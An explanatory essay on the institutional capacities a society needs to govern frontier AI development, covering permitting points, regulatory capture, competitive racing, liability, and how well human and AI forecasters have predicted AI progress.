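# Institutional capacities needed to govern the development of advanced AI safely

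## What must a society be able to do to decide on advanced AI?

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones built so far. Older AI programs usually did one job, such as sorting mail, whereas a general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and help plan a laboratory experiment. A few companies and state bodies, known as developers, build the most capable systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how, until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model only when its developer announced it or chose to warn them beforehand.

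A society that wants a say in whether and when more capable AI systems are built must be able to anticipate them, judge how dangerous they are, reach a decision that people will accept, and enforce it. Besides a law, this takes institutional capacity, meaning the people, information, money, procedures and independence that let a public body do its task. This capacity also matters to those who think public control of AI development is premature or dangerous, since a body that judges badly can forbid harmless work as easily as it can allow dangerous work.

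### The proposals of 2023

The question took its present form in July 2023 with *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that frontier models pose an unusual problem for regulators because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once many people can reach it, and the abilities spread quickly through copying, theft or open publication. It proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and some means of securing compliance. The paper considered licensing as one such means, but only for the highest-risk activities. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it. The paper also warned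 that hasty rules could entrench an immature understanding of the technology, burden safety research and strengthen the largest companies.

In the same month, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, first listed eight functions that someone would have to perform internationally, then considered which organisations should perform them. Four of the functions concern research and access, such as building scientific consensus on risks. The other four concern rules, including setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. They found that existing bodies performed only a few of these functions. They then grouped the eight functions into four model institutions with precedents in other fields, including the UN's climate panel and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

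By November 2023, when *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) surveyed the field, proposals ranged from licensing regimes to temporary or permanent pauses and new international organisations. Most of them assumed that some institution would be able to carry them out.

### How a model comes into being

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers (its parameters, or weights) that it learns from examples, rather than on rules that a programmer writes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers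 that people prefer, and developers alternate between training and testing until it meets their specifications. They then build it into a system with filters, tools and an interface, deploy that system, and continue to monitor and update it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers plan extensively beforehand.

A developer can deploy an AI system internally or release it for use outside the organisation. Internal deployment is less visible and usually comes first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as the use of a system for real work only inside the organisation that made it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at weeks or months for the most capable models; for OpenAI's GPT-4 it lasted about six months. Some models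 may never be released.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, early signs in training pointed to very strong capabilities. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review, its first before internal use of a model, to check that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and on 7 April Anthropic announced that only a limited set of partners would get access, for defensive security work. Government organisations were among the outside testers, but Anthropic made the decisions.

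### Where permission could apply

An authority could first step in before the training run, the long computation that produces a model. Belfield sketched how a duty to notify the government of a planned run could grow into a duty to submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough), and eventually into a requirement for approval, like the one that already applies to rocket launches. Because the model does not exist yet, nobody can steal, leak or misuse it, but regulators cannot test it either. They need a stand-in for capability, and the usual choice is compute, the computing power used in training. Belfield described 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, and acknowledged that the scheme would be much less attractive if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs. That concern is already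 relevant, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, which a threshold on training compute only partly captures.

Developers could also be required to get permission before they start using a model internally. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model can do harm, or be obtained by people who would misuse it, before any customer sees it. They compared this to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even for test flights. Inside a company, a model often runs with fewer safeguards and wider access than the public version, including, according to Kwon and Casper, the ability to launch training runs and change experimental code. Recent laws in California and New York require developers to describe how they manage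 catastrophic risk from internal use and to report on it regularly, but Delaney and colleagues point out that these laws set no minimum standard for the plan. The laws require disclosure, but not outside approval before staff start using a model. In the European Union, duties to assess and reduce systemic risk begin before a model reaches the market. Whether the AI Act covers a model that is never put on the market is open to interpretation, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out readings on both sides.

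In practice, it is hard to tell when internal use begins. Developers continuously adjust in-house systems and connect them to one another, so the system in use may soon differ from the one that was approved. AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, make this worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that they blur the boundaries between development, testing and deployment on which most risk management relies.

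The most familiar time to require approval is before release, as regulators do with medicines. By then testers can examine the finished model, but the developer has already paid to build it and wants a return. After release, an authority can still order changes or withdrawal if the model runs on computers that the developer controls. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall those copies, so an authority can only control access to such a model before its release.

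At each of these points, a society can permit the activity, permit it with conditions, delay it, or forbid it. Conditions might include more tests, stronger security, or a restricted set of users. A delay might last until a set date or until certain evidence is available. The decision can differ from one point to the next. For example, a government might allow a training run and internal research but forbid publication of the weights. Doing nothing in effect permits the activity, unless the law requires a licence, in which case it in effect forbids it.

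Being able to give any of these answers does not commit a society to a particular one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, makes this point in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he separates "building the brakes" from deciding to use them. He thinks the case for having the option to restrain development is strong, but warns that restraint in practice may concentrate power or cede ground to authoritarian states.

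### Four capacities and what passes between them

Forecasting comes first because the other work takes time to prepare. Forecasters estimate which abilities are likely to appear, roughly when, and who will have them. Policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence may act too late, and those who move early may impose rules that are useless or harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". No single prediction resolves this dilemma. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes that public bodies plan for three cases (progress slows, continues at its current rate, or accelerates) and maintain a permanent function to monitor capabilities. Forecasters then list the dangers worth testing for and estimate when the tests must be ready.

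Risk assessors apply that list to an existing or planned model. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and weigh the results together with the safeguards around it. Decision-makers need assessors to estimate the danger, state how uncertain the estimate is, and indicate roughly how much particular conditions would reduce the danger. Assessors who reported only "safe" or "unsafe" would leave decision-makers little to decide and would hide a judgment about acceptable risk inside a technical finding.

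The society must then use the estimate to make a legitimate decision, meaning one that people have reason to accept even if they lose by it. The losers may be rich companies, or citizens waiting for a medicine that a stronger model might have helped to find, and a decision that they reject outright will not last. Enforcers then need a rule precise enough for them to check whether it is being followed. They detect breaches, stop them and impose penalties, and they report what they learn from inspections and accidents to the forecasters and assessors.

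*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) presents a comparable scheme. Developers stay out of trouble as long as the most capable systems they build remain within a "safety range", the set of systems they know how to build safely. Risk evaluation, which for Carlsmith includes forecasting, tracks both the range and the systems. Capability restraint, which combines deciding and enforcing, holds development back where necessary. A third factor, technical progress on safety, widens the range itself, so a society that makes such progress needs restraint less often. Carlsmith adds "backdrop capacity", the general health of a society's institutions, science and public discussion, on which the other three depend.

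Since each step depends on the one before, moderate weaknesses add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society forecasts a given danger in time with probability 0.7, assesses it correctly with probability 0.6, reaches a sound and accepted decision with probability 0.5, and enforces that decision with probability 0.8. If the four are independent, the chance that all succeed is

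0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.168,

or about 17%, although no single step is worse than a coin toss. Raising decision-making, the weakest link, from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the total to about 27%. Perfect enforcement lifts it only to 21%. In a product, what counts is the ratio of improvement, and going from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the result by 1.6, whereas going from 0.8 to 1 multiplies it by 1.25. A government that spends its whole effort on inspectors and penalties may therefore gain less than it expects.

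The 17% figure assumes that the four steps succeed or fail independently. If they don't, the true chance of complete success could be anywhere from zero to 50% with the same four numbers, depending on how the failures coincide. If failures share a cause, such as a lack of expert staff, they will tend to occur together, and all four steps will succeed more than 17% of the time. The chance falls below 17% if success at one step makes another harder, as when a strict decision drives developers to evade it. Shared causes also affect which improvements help most. If better staffing raised each step's probability of success by just 0.1, the chance of complete success would rise to about 30%, more than fixing the weakest step would achieve.

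The multiplication also doesn't account for how one step can make up for a failure at another, as when a good assessor catches a danger that the forecasters missed. And 17% is not the probability that things turn out well, because a society may fail at every step and still be lucky if the model was harmless.

### Authority without capacity

Authority is the legal right to decide. A body can have authority without the capacity to use it, or have both but lack legitimacy, for example if the public believes that the companies it regulates have captured it. A body can also have capacity without authority. Government testers who examined Mythos Preview had the skill to assess it, but Anthropic decided whether to release it.

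A US state's plan for AI shows two of these shortages, in authority and in staff. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which draws on interviews with members of the group behind the plan, finds that the executive could set up oversight teams and inventories of AI systems alone, but public enforcement needed an act of the legislature, where the relevant bills remained in committee. A new statute would not have fixed the staff shortage. One member explained that the group had paced some commitments to the available staff, because they "would require too much effort and human capacity" from the people who would have to fulfil them.

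The same pattern shows up across countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed the public record of 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. More than half had relatively stable arrangements for laws, policies and ethical rules, and about two-thirds had them for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety audits, around a quarter for reporting incidents and near misses, and only about a fifth for reducing risks and controlling deployment. The assessment leaves out most countries, and because it covers published arrangements, it may miss confidential work and may credit bodies that do little in practice. Still, the gap between making rules and doing practical safety work is wide. One would expect this, because a legislature can pass a law in a session, while a testing team needs specialists,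 tools and years of steady funding.

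## Why might existing institutions fail?

Governments might close the gap between writing rules and doing practical safety work as they hire staff and gain experience. Several authors, however, think that some features of AI development would make familiar kinds of institution fail even with generous funding. Their arguments concern speed, information, political influence, competition, and irreversible accidents.

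### Rules take longer to make than models

Legal scholars call the lag between a technology and the law that governs it the "pacing problem". A legislature usually acts after a harm has become visible. It then has to agree on a law, which an agency has to turn into detailed requirements. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes three years and that developers release a new generation of models every six months. The requirements then take effect six generations after the models that prompted them. Requirements based on a technical feature, such as the size of a training run, may by then apply to the wrong systems.

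Institutions are also slow to correct their rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes "ossification", in which procedural duties and legal risks make revising a rule so burdensome that a US agency leaves the old one in place and uses informal guidance instead. Dickinson opposes most legislation aimed at particular technologies, so people on both sides of the debate accept this point. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that traditional tools of government are both slow and poorly suited to a technology that will affect every sector. It proposes that governments set the goals of regulation and rely on markets to develop technical methods for reaching them.

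Data protection law is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument that law cannot keep pace with technology. It dates from the early 1970s, and legislators have kept adapting it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that it has no specific rules for security cameras or workplace monitoring, yet its broad provisions on personal data apply to both. Slow lawmaking is therefore mainly a problem for detailed technical rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also notes that amendment and interpretation keep law up to date, but predicts that law will fall behind again when AI systems differ markedly from today's. Governments can also act quickly with powers they already hold, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

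Even when a law is broadly worded, someone has to decide what a general duty of care requires of a particular model that its developer wants to release next month, and a court may take years to do so.

### Developers know more than regulators

Regulators rely mostly on what a developer chooses or has to disclose to learn how it trained a model, what its own tests found and what it plans to build next. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) reports a theoretical result from Callander's earlier work with a co-author that policymakers struggle to get firms to reveal what they know about potential harms, because the firms hope to profit from the technology, and that more competition makes this harder. Competition may have this effect because a firm that reports a danger risks a delay while its rivals carry on.

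Medicines regulators also know less than the companies they oversee, so they refuse to let a company sell a drug until it has submitted trial data. Disclosure helps less with AI, because developers themselves often cannot predict how a model will acquire new abilities or explain why it behaves as it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that test results alone do not reliably predict what a model will do in the real world. Reporting requirements can only give governments what developers already know, so governments that want to know more need their own testers or must pay for the research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues for reporting requirements because they would give outside researchers evidence to work with.

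### Regulators may come to depend on the companies they regulate

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence that produces a policy harmful to the public interest. People often use the term more broadly, for any influence an industry has on its regulator. The narrower definition excludes ordinary consultation, some of which regulators need because companies have much of the expertise.

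Wei and colleagues listed 15 ways in which an industry can influence policy, then interviewed 17 experts about US policy on general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews. Companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others, and they supply the default standards and measurements. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and selective control of information in nine. These channels make the information problem worse, because a regulator without its own tests has to rely on the developers' measurements and may also adopt their view of what matters. The interviews are evidence of what experts perceive, not of how often regulatory capture occurs, and the experts came from academia, government and civil society rather than from the companies.

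Callander, a political economist at Stanford, gives another reason why waiting to regulate is risky. Society often learns about a technology's harms only by using it, so a policymaker may sensibly let an industry grow before deciding how to regulate it. But growth also brings the industry money, employees who vote, and public sympathy. By the time the policymaker has worked out the right rule, the industry may be strong enough to block it. Callander therefore describes regulation as a race between policymakers learning and an industry gaining power. The cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections, shows how fast an industry can gain political power. Callander's essay explains how this race works but does not estimate how far it has gone for AI.

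Opponents of new regulation see the risk of regulatory capture as a reason to write fewer rules. In the classic theory, established firms welcome strict rules because these keep out newcomers. Dickinson favors fewer rules because he expects the largest technology companies to shape any that are meant to constrain them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. But it warns that lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry, which all stand to lose income to AI, could each press a central regulator to hold AI back.

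The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared weak regulation, or none. If companies can use their influence to prevent regulation, declining to create a regulator does not avoid capture. The risk of capture is more relevant to when to create an agency and how to design it than to whether to create one. Callander suggests creating a dedicated agency early, or clearly assigning AI to an existing one, so that companies cannot seek out the agency friendliest to them.

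### The gains from racing are private and the risks are shared

A developer that moves faster than its rivals keeps much of the gain, but other people bear most of the loss if its system causes a disaster. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two competing companies could each skip a round of safety testing. Skipping the tests wins a company 10 units of business from its rival and adds 20 units of expected harm, of which each company bears 1 and the public bears 18.

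A company does better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, skipping gains the company 9 instead of nothing, and if the rival skips, it loses 2 instead of 11. Both therefore skip. Neither wins any business from the other, each loses 2, and the public bears 36 units of expected harm. A cautious company faces the same choice as a reckless one, and only a rule or agreement that binds both changes the outcome.

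*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) recounts how Anthropic revised its voluntary safety policy in February 2026, citing competitive pressure as one reason. The company had promised not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards. Under the new version, it would delay development only if it both led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports wider concern among safety researchers that developers are quietly raising their risk thresholds and releasing models without published safety evaluations.

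The *Singapore Consensus* offers evidence that safety failures can result from inadequate incentives rather than ignorance. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives were not enough to prevent them.

Competition can also favour safety. The same document notes that worries about safety and risk have become a leading obstacle to businesses adopting AI, so a developer can win customers with a more reliable product. Wallsten adds that having several developers avoids a single point of failure, that outsiders can audit open models, and that rapid iteration may expose flaws sooner than a central review would. These benefits are most convincing when the customer would suffer the harm, because few customers will pay extra to protect strangers from a cyberattack or an epidemic. Governments also compete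 with one another. Many see AI as essential to their economic and strategic future, so a national regulator may come under pressure to relax its rules.

### A first accident may be too late

Safety institutions in many fields learn from accidents. Investigators find a cause, regulators or courts change what they require, and the next accident becomes less likely. This works only if accidents are small enough to survive and frequent enough to study. It fails if the first serious accident is also the largest, or if nobody can reverse the step that led to it, such as publishing a model's weights.

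Years without an accident are weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of 20 years without one is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. An institution that relies on accidents to reveal risks would probably see none in that time and might conclude that its precautions were excessive.

This argument applies only to catastrophic harms. Fraud, biased hiring software and car crashes are already common enough for institutions to learn from. Some scholars doubt that catastrophic harms deserve priority. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* describes the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, whose short-term effects are more pressing than hypothetical superintelligence.

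Institutions can also learn from near misses. Wallsten cites a history of nuclear weapons management in which safety came more from improvised engineering and narrow escapes than from strategic theory. But someone has to record near misses and pass on the lessons, and most of the governments in the readiness study have no settled arrangements for this.

### What 24 governments have in place

The World Internet Conference study of November 2026 found governments further ahead on rules than on practical safety work. It covers six dimensions of readiness, divided into 22 indicators and 130 yes-or-no questions. It places each country in one of five tiers for each indicator and counts the top two as "relatively stable arrangements". The shares of countries in those two tiers are easier to interpret alongside what a country had to show to reach them.

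| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries | Main conditions for the top two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | about two-thirds | National AI standards, participation in the international standards committee, and one supporting arrangement such as a certification scheme |
| Monitoring risks | about two-thirds | An official body responsible for monitoring and an official risk report, with regular publication or warnings |
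| Reporting incidents and near misses | about a quarter | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of handling a specific incident since 2024 |
| Controlling deployment | about a fifth | Requirements on systems, arrangements to suspend or withdraw them, and at least one actual intervention since 2024 |

The conditions are harder to meet in the lower rows. A country can count as stable on standards by adopting international ones, joining a committee and publishing a plan. To count as stable on deployment control, it must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted something, so a government with ample powers but no occasion to use them would fall into a lower tier. Some of the gap between two-thirds and one-fifth therefore comes from the scoring. The rest still fits the argument about first accidents. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the study recommends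 having testing, thresholds and the means to shut a system down in place before deployment, but few countries can point to a working example.

The study scores public evidence, not performance, so a single intervention, wise or not, satisfies the condition on deployment control. It excludes military AI, covers countries chosen partly for the availability of public information, and gives no overall scores or rankings. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income and only three are lower-middle- or low-income, so results worldwide may be worse.

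The writing group came from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the three co-leads, is at the University of Cambridge. Contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the AI developer MiniMax. China is among the countries assessed, so the group was partly judging its own government. But the appendix describes the criteria in enough detail for others to repeat the assessment.

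### The case for the law that already exists

Dickinson argues that general legal principles can handle AI without new statutes or agencies. For example, ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law can cover this seemingly new kind of case because it requires publication and fault but has never required a human author. A developer could therefore be liable if a defective design produced the statement, or if the company kept publishing it after learning of the error. Much the same reasoning applies to a crash caused by a badly designed self-driving car.

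Dickinson admits that the usual ways of finding fault falter when nobody can trace the cause of an accident inside a neural network. Courts can still use two older doctrines. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes without any proof of carelessness. Under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court presumes carelessness when this kind of accident ordinarily happens only through negligence, and the defendant must show that it took adequate care.

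Dickinson also warns that special rules can become misguided. When passenger elevators spread in the nineteenth century, courts applied ordinary duties of care, but legislatures soon added their own requirements. Dickinson notes that some of the early statutes usefully required safety clutches and automatic doors, but a later New York law barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. A specialised regulator may also be too cautious. The US Food and Drug Administration takes the blame if it approves a harmful drug, but the deaths of patients waiting for a good one go largely unnoticed. An AI regulator would face the same incentive.

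Other sceptics of new institutions would expand the role of existing regulators instead of relying on courts. Tech Policy Press lists a wider consumer protection mandate for the Federal Trade Commission, bias audits of hiring software, and antitrust action against concentration in the AI industry.

Liability may well be enough for many harms. The main objection is that it works only after the event and only up to what a defendant can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most 1% of its value, or $1 billion. Even a perfect court would leave it with about a hundredth of the incentive it should have. Dickinson recommends private insurance for unexpected losses, but insurers set prices from past claims, and there are no past claims for a new kind of disaster.

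Sector regulators have a different limitation. They oversee an AI system only once somebody puts it into a medical device or a bank, whereas a training run belongs to no sector. Wallsten, who runs the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, similarly argues that existing law, suitably adapted, can govern much of what AI does in medicine, finance or transport, but cannot settle how frontier development should proceed across borders.

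### Missing ideas or missing will

Wallsten blames the failure to govern frontier AI development on a lack of analysis rather than a lack of political will. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety requirements before training, President Biden's executive order on reporting was revoked after the change of administration, and successive international summits had narrower goals. In Wallsten's view, these efforts failed partly because nobody had worked out what to govern. Even "AI safety" has at least four meanings, from making systems pursue the intended goals to designing public institutions, so people who use the phrase misunderstand one another.

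Wallsten proposes an AI research institute modelled on the RAND Corporation, the American institute that helped develop nuclear strategy after the Second World War. Over about 15 years, RAND's researchers and their associates produced concepts such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Governments could use these concepts to reason about which weapons and agreements made war less likely. The AI institute would have about 14 resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year from an endowment that donors could not withdraw. It would study competition between developers and test whether safety policies change their behaviour, without needing access to AI models.

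Wallsten argues that existing bodies cannot easily do this work. A new government can redirect a public institute, as happened to the US AI Safety Institute within two years of its founding. Universities have their own priorities, and Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Bodies that depend on industry money drift towards consensus.

Wallsten objects to the plan, arguing that governments might do better to copy arrangements that already work, such as international certification in aviation. Wallsten also argues that AI may be too diffuse a problem for any strategic theory, and that nobody knows whether the nuclear concepts would have emerged without RAND, whose faith in rational behaviour contributed to serious misjudgements in Vietnam.

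Wallsten's own evidence raises a further objection. Anthropic cited its competitors when it loosened its policy, not the lack of a concept. The incidents that the *Singapore Consensus* describes happened even though researchers knew the remedies. Better analysis would have changed little in such cases unless somebody had the power and the incentive to act on it. Wallsten's claim is stronger for the choice between institutions, because few studies have measured whether summits, codes of conduct or safety institutes change what developers do.

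Timing is the other difficulty. Wallsten expects the research to take a decade or more. If Callander is right, the industry would spend those years gaining the power to resist whatever the scholars recommended, so the research would have to run alongside rule-making rather than come before it.

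## Can AI progress be forecast in time to act?

A permitting authority cannot wait a decade for better concepts, so it depends on forecasts. Since 2021, progress on technical tests has mostly been faster than forecasters predicted, although older predictions about AI often overestimated progress.

### What a permitting decision needs from a forecast

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, opens its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by stating that AI agents may match human researchers on challenging, months-long projects "in under a decade" if recent trends hold. That is reasonable for an introduction, but an authority could not plan around it because it gives no probability and only a vague date.

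A usable forecast specifies a testable capability, a date, a probability, and the policy it assumes. For example, a hypothetical forecast might give a 30% chance that, with no new rules, at least one developer will have a model by June 2028 that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. If large training runs need approval, the chance might be 15%. Decision-makers could then see that requiring approval would lower the chance by 15 percentage points. The forecast includes unreleased models because developers use models internally first.

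The comparison between policies is the hardest part to check, because a society adopts only one of them and nobody observes what would have happened under the other.

### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to choose a measure, plot it against time and extend the line. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) is the best-known example. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and, for each model, fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. The researchers found that the horizons of leading models had been doubling about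 every seven months.

This forecast held up well at first, though progress was faster than it predicted. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares the trend with four later models, from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and finds that each reached the predicted task length one to three months early.

The measure then became less useful as models improved. In February 2026, METR (2026) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so they barely distinguish between models that can do nearly all of them. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* instead criticizes the tasks as unrealistic. If they are, a longer horizon may be a poor guide to how a model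 would do in an ordinary job.

A second measure, pretraining loss, has no such ceiling in practice. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms.

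In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A forecast made in January 2026 by extending the earlier line would have badly overestimated loss by the summer.

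The steep fall in the new line may continue or get steeper if AI systems are now speeding up the research that improves pre-training. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. In that case the steep stretch is a catch-up that will end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the sample of code was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Thirteen data points are too few to show which explanation is right.

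A forecaster also has to infer from loss which abilities a model will have that could be dangerous. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. It leaves out everything the model learns later. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, largely because of o3's additional training.

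Some broader measures of capability do not track loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tried to explain in a note of 5 December why two capability indices stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss departed from its own trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time that developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, while the fourth showed no acceleration. An authority that follows a single measure could therefore miss a change, or see one that matters little.

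### Scoring a forecaster

Forecasters have to use judgment to decide which trends to trust, so somebody has to check whose judgment is good. The usual tool is the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup> over a set of yes-or-no questions, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

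Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that AI models will pass each of three safety-relevant tests by the end of the year, and answers 90%, 60% and 20%. Models pass the first test and fail the other two. The score is

[(0.9 − 1)<sup>2</sup> + (0.6 − 0)<sup>2</sup> + (0.2 − 0)<sup>2</sup>] / 3 = (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3 ≈ 0.14.

A forecaster who leaned the same way but answered 100%, 100% and 0% would score 0.33, worse than someone who said 50% every time. The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70%, but a worse 0.25 by reporting 90%.

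### How human forecasters have done

Expert surveys are quick and cover long periods, but the answers are unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers on when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

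Forecasting tournaments use narrower questions, whose answers become known on a set date. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how models would perform on several benchmarks a year later. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best score was about 50%. Progress on making models robust against deliberate tricks was somewhat slower than they had predicted.

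The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests on subjects such as elections and wars. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this an average probability of 2.3% and the AI experts 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. Treated as single forecasts, those averages have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. One question is a weak test, but the superforecasters showed no special insight into this one, and the experts did only slightly better.

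Older forecasts often expected AI to progress faster than it did. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Recent forecasts have repeatedly underestimated progress, but that pattern could end, so it would be a mistake to correct every new forecast by moving its date earlier.

### AI systems as forecasters

Developers and start-ups now build AI systems that search the news and estimate the probabilities of future events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared such bots with professional forecasters since 2024. In its spring 2026 round, ten professionals and 173 bots answered questions about events due within months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the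 ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. It then compared the two teams on 99 questions.

The table adds Metaculus's four earlier rounds and the summer 2026 round, which Ben Wilson described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Round | Bots' average score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
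|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | a statistical tie |

For four rounds the bots made no clear progress, and then the gap between them and the professionals almost vanished. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted this. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that an AI system placed third in the separate Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in September.

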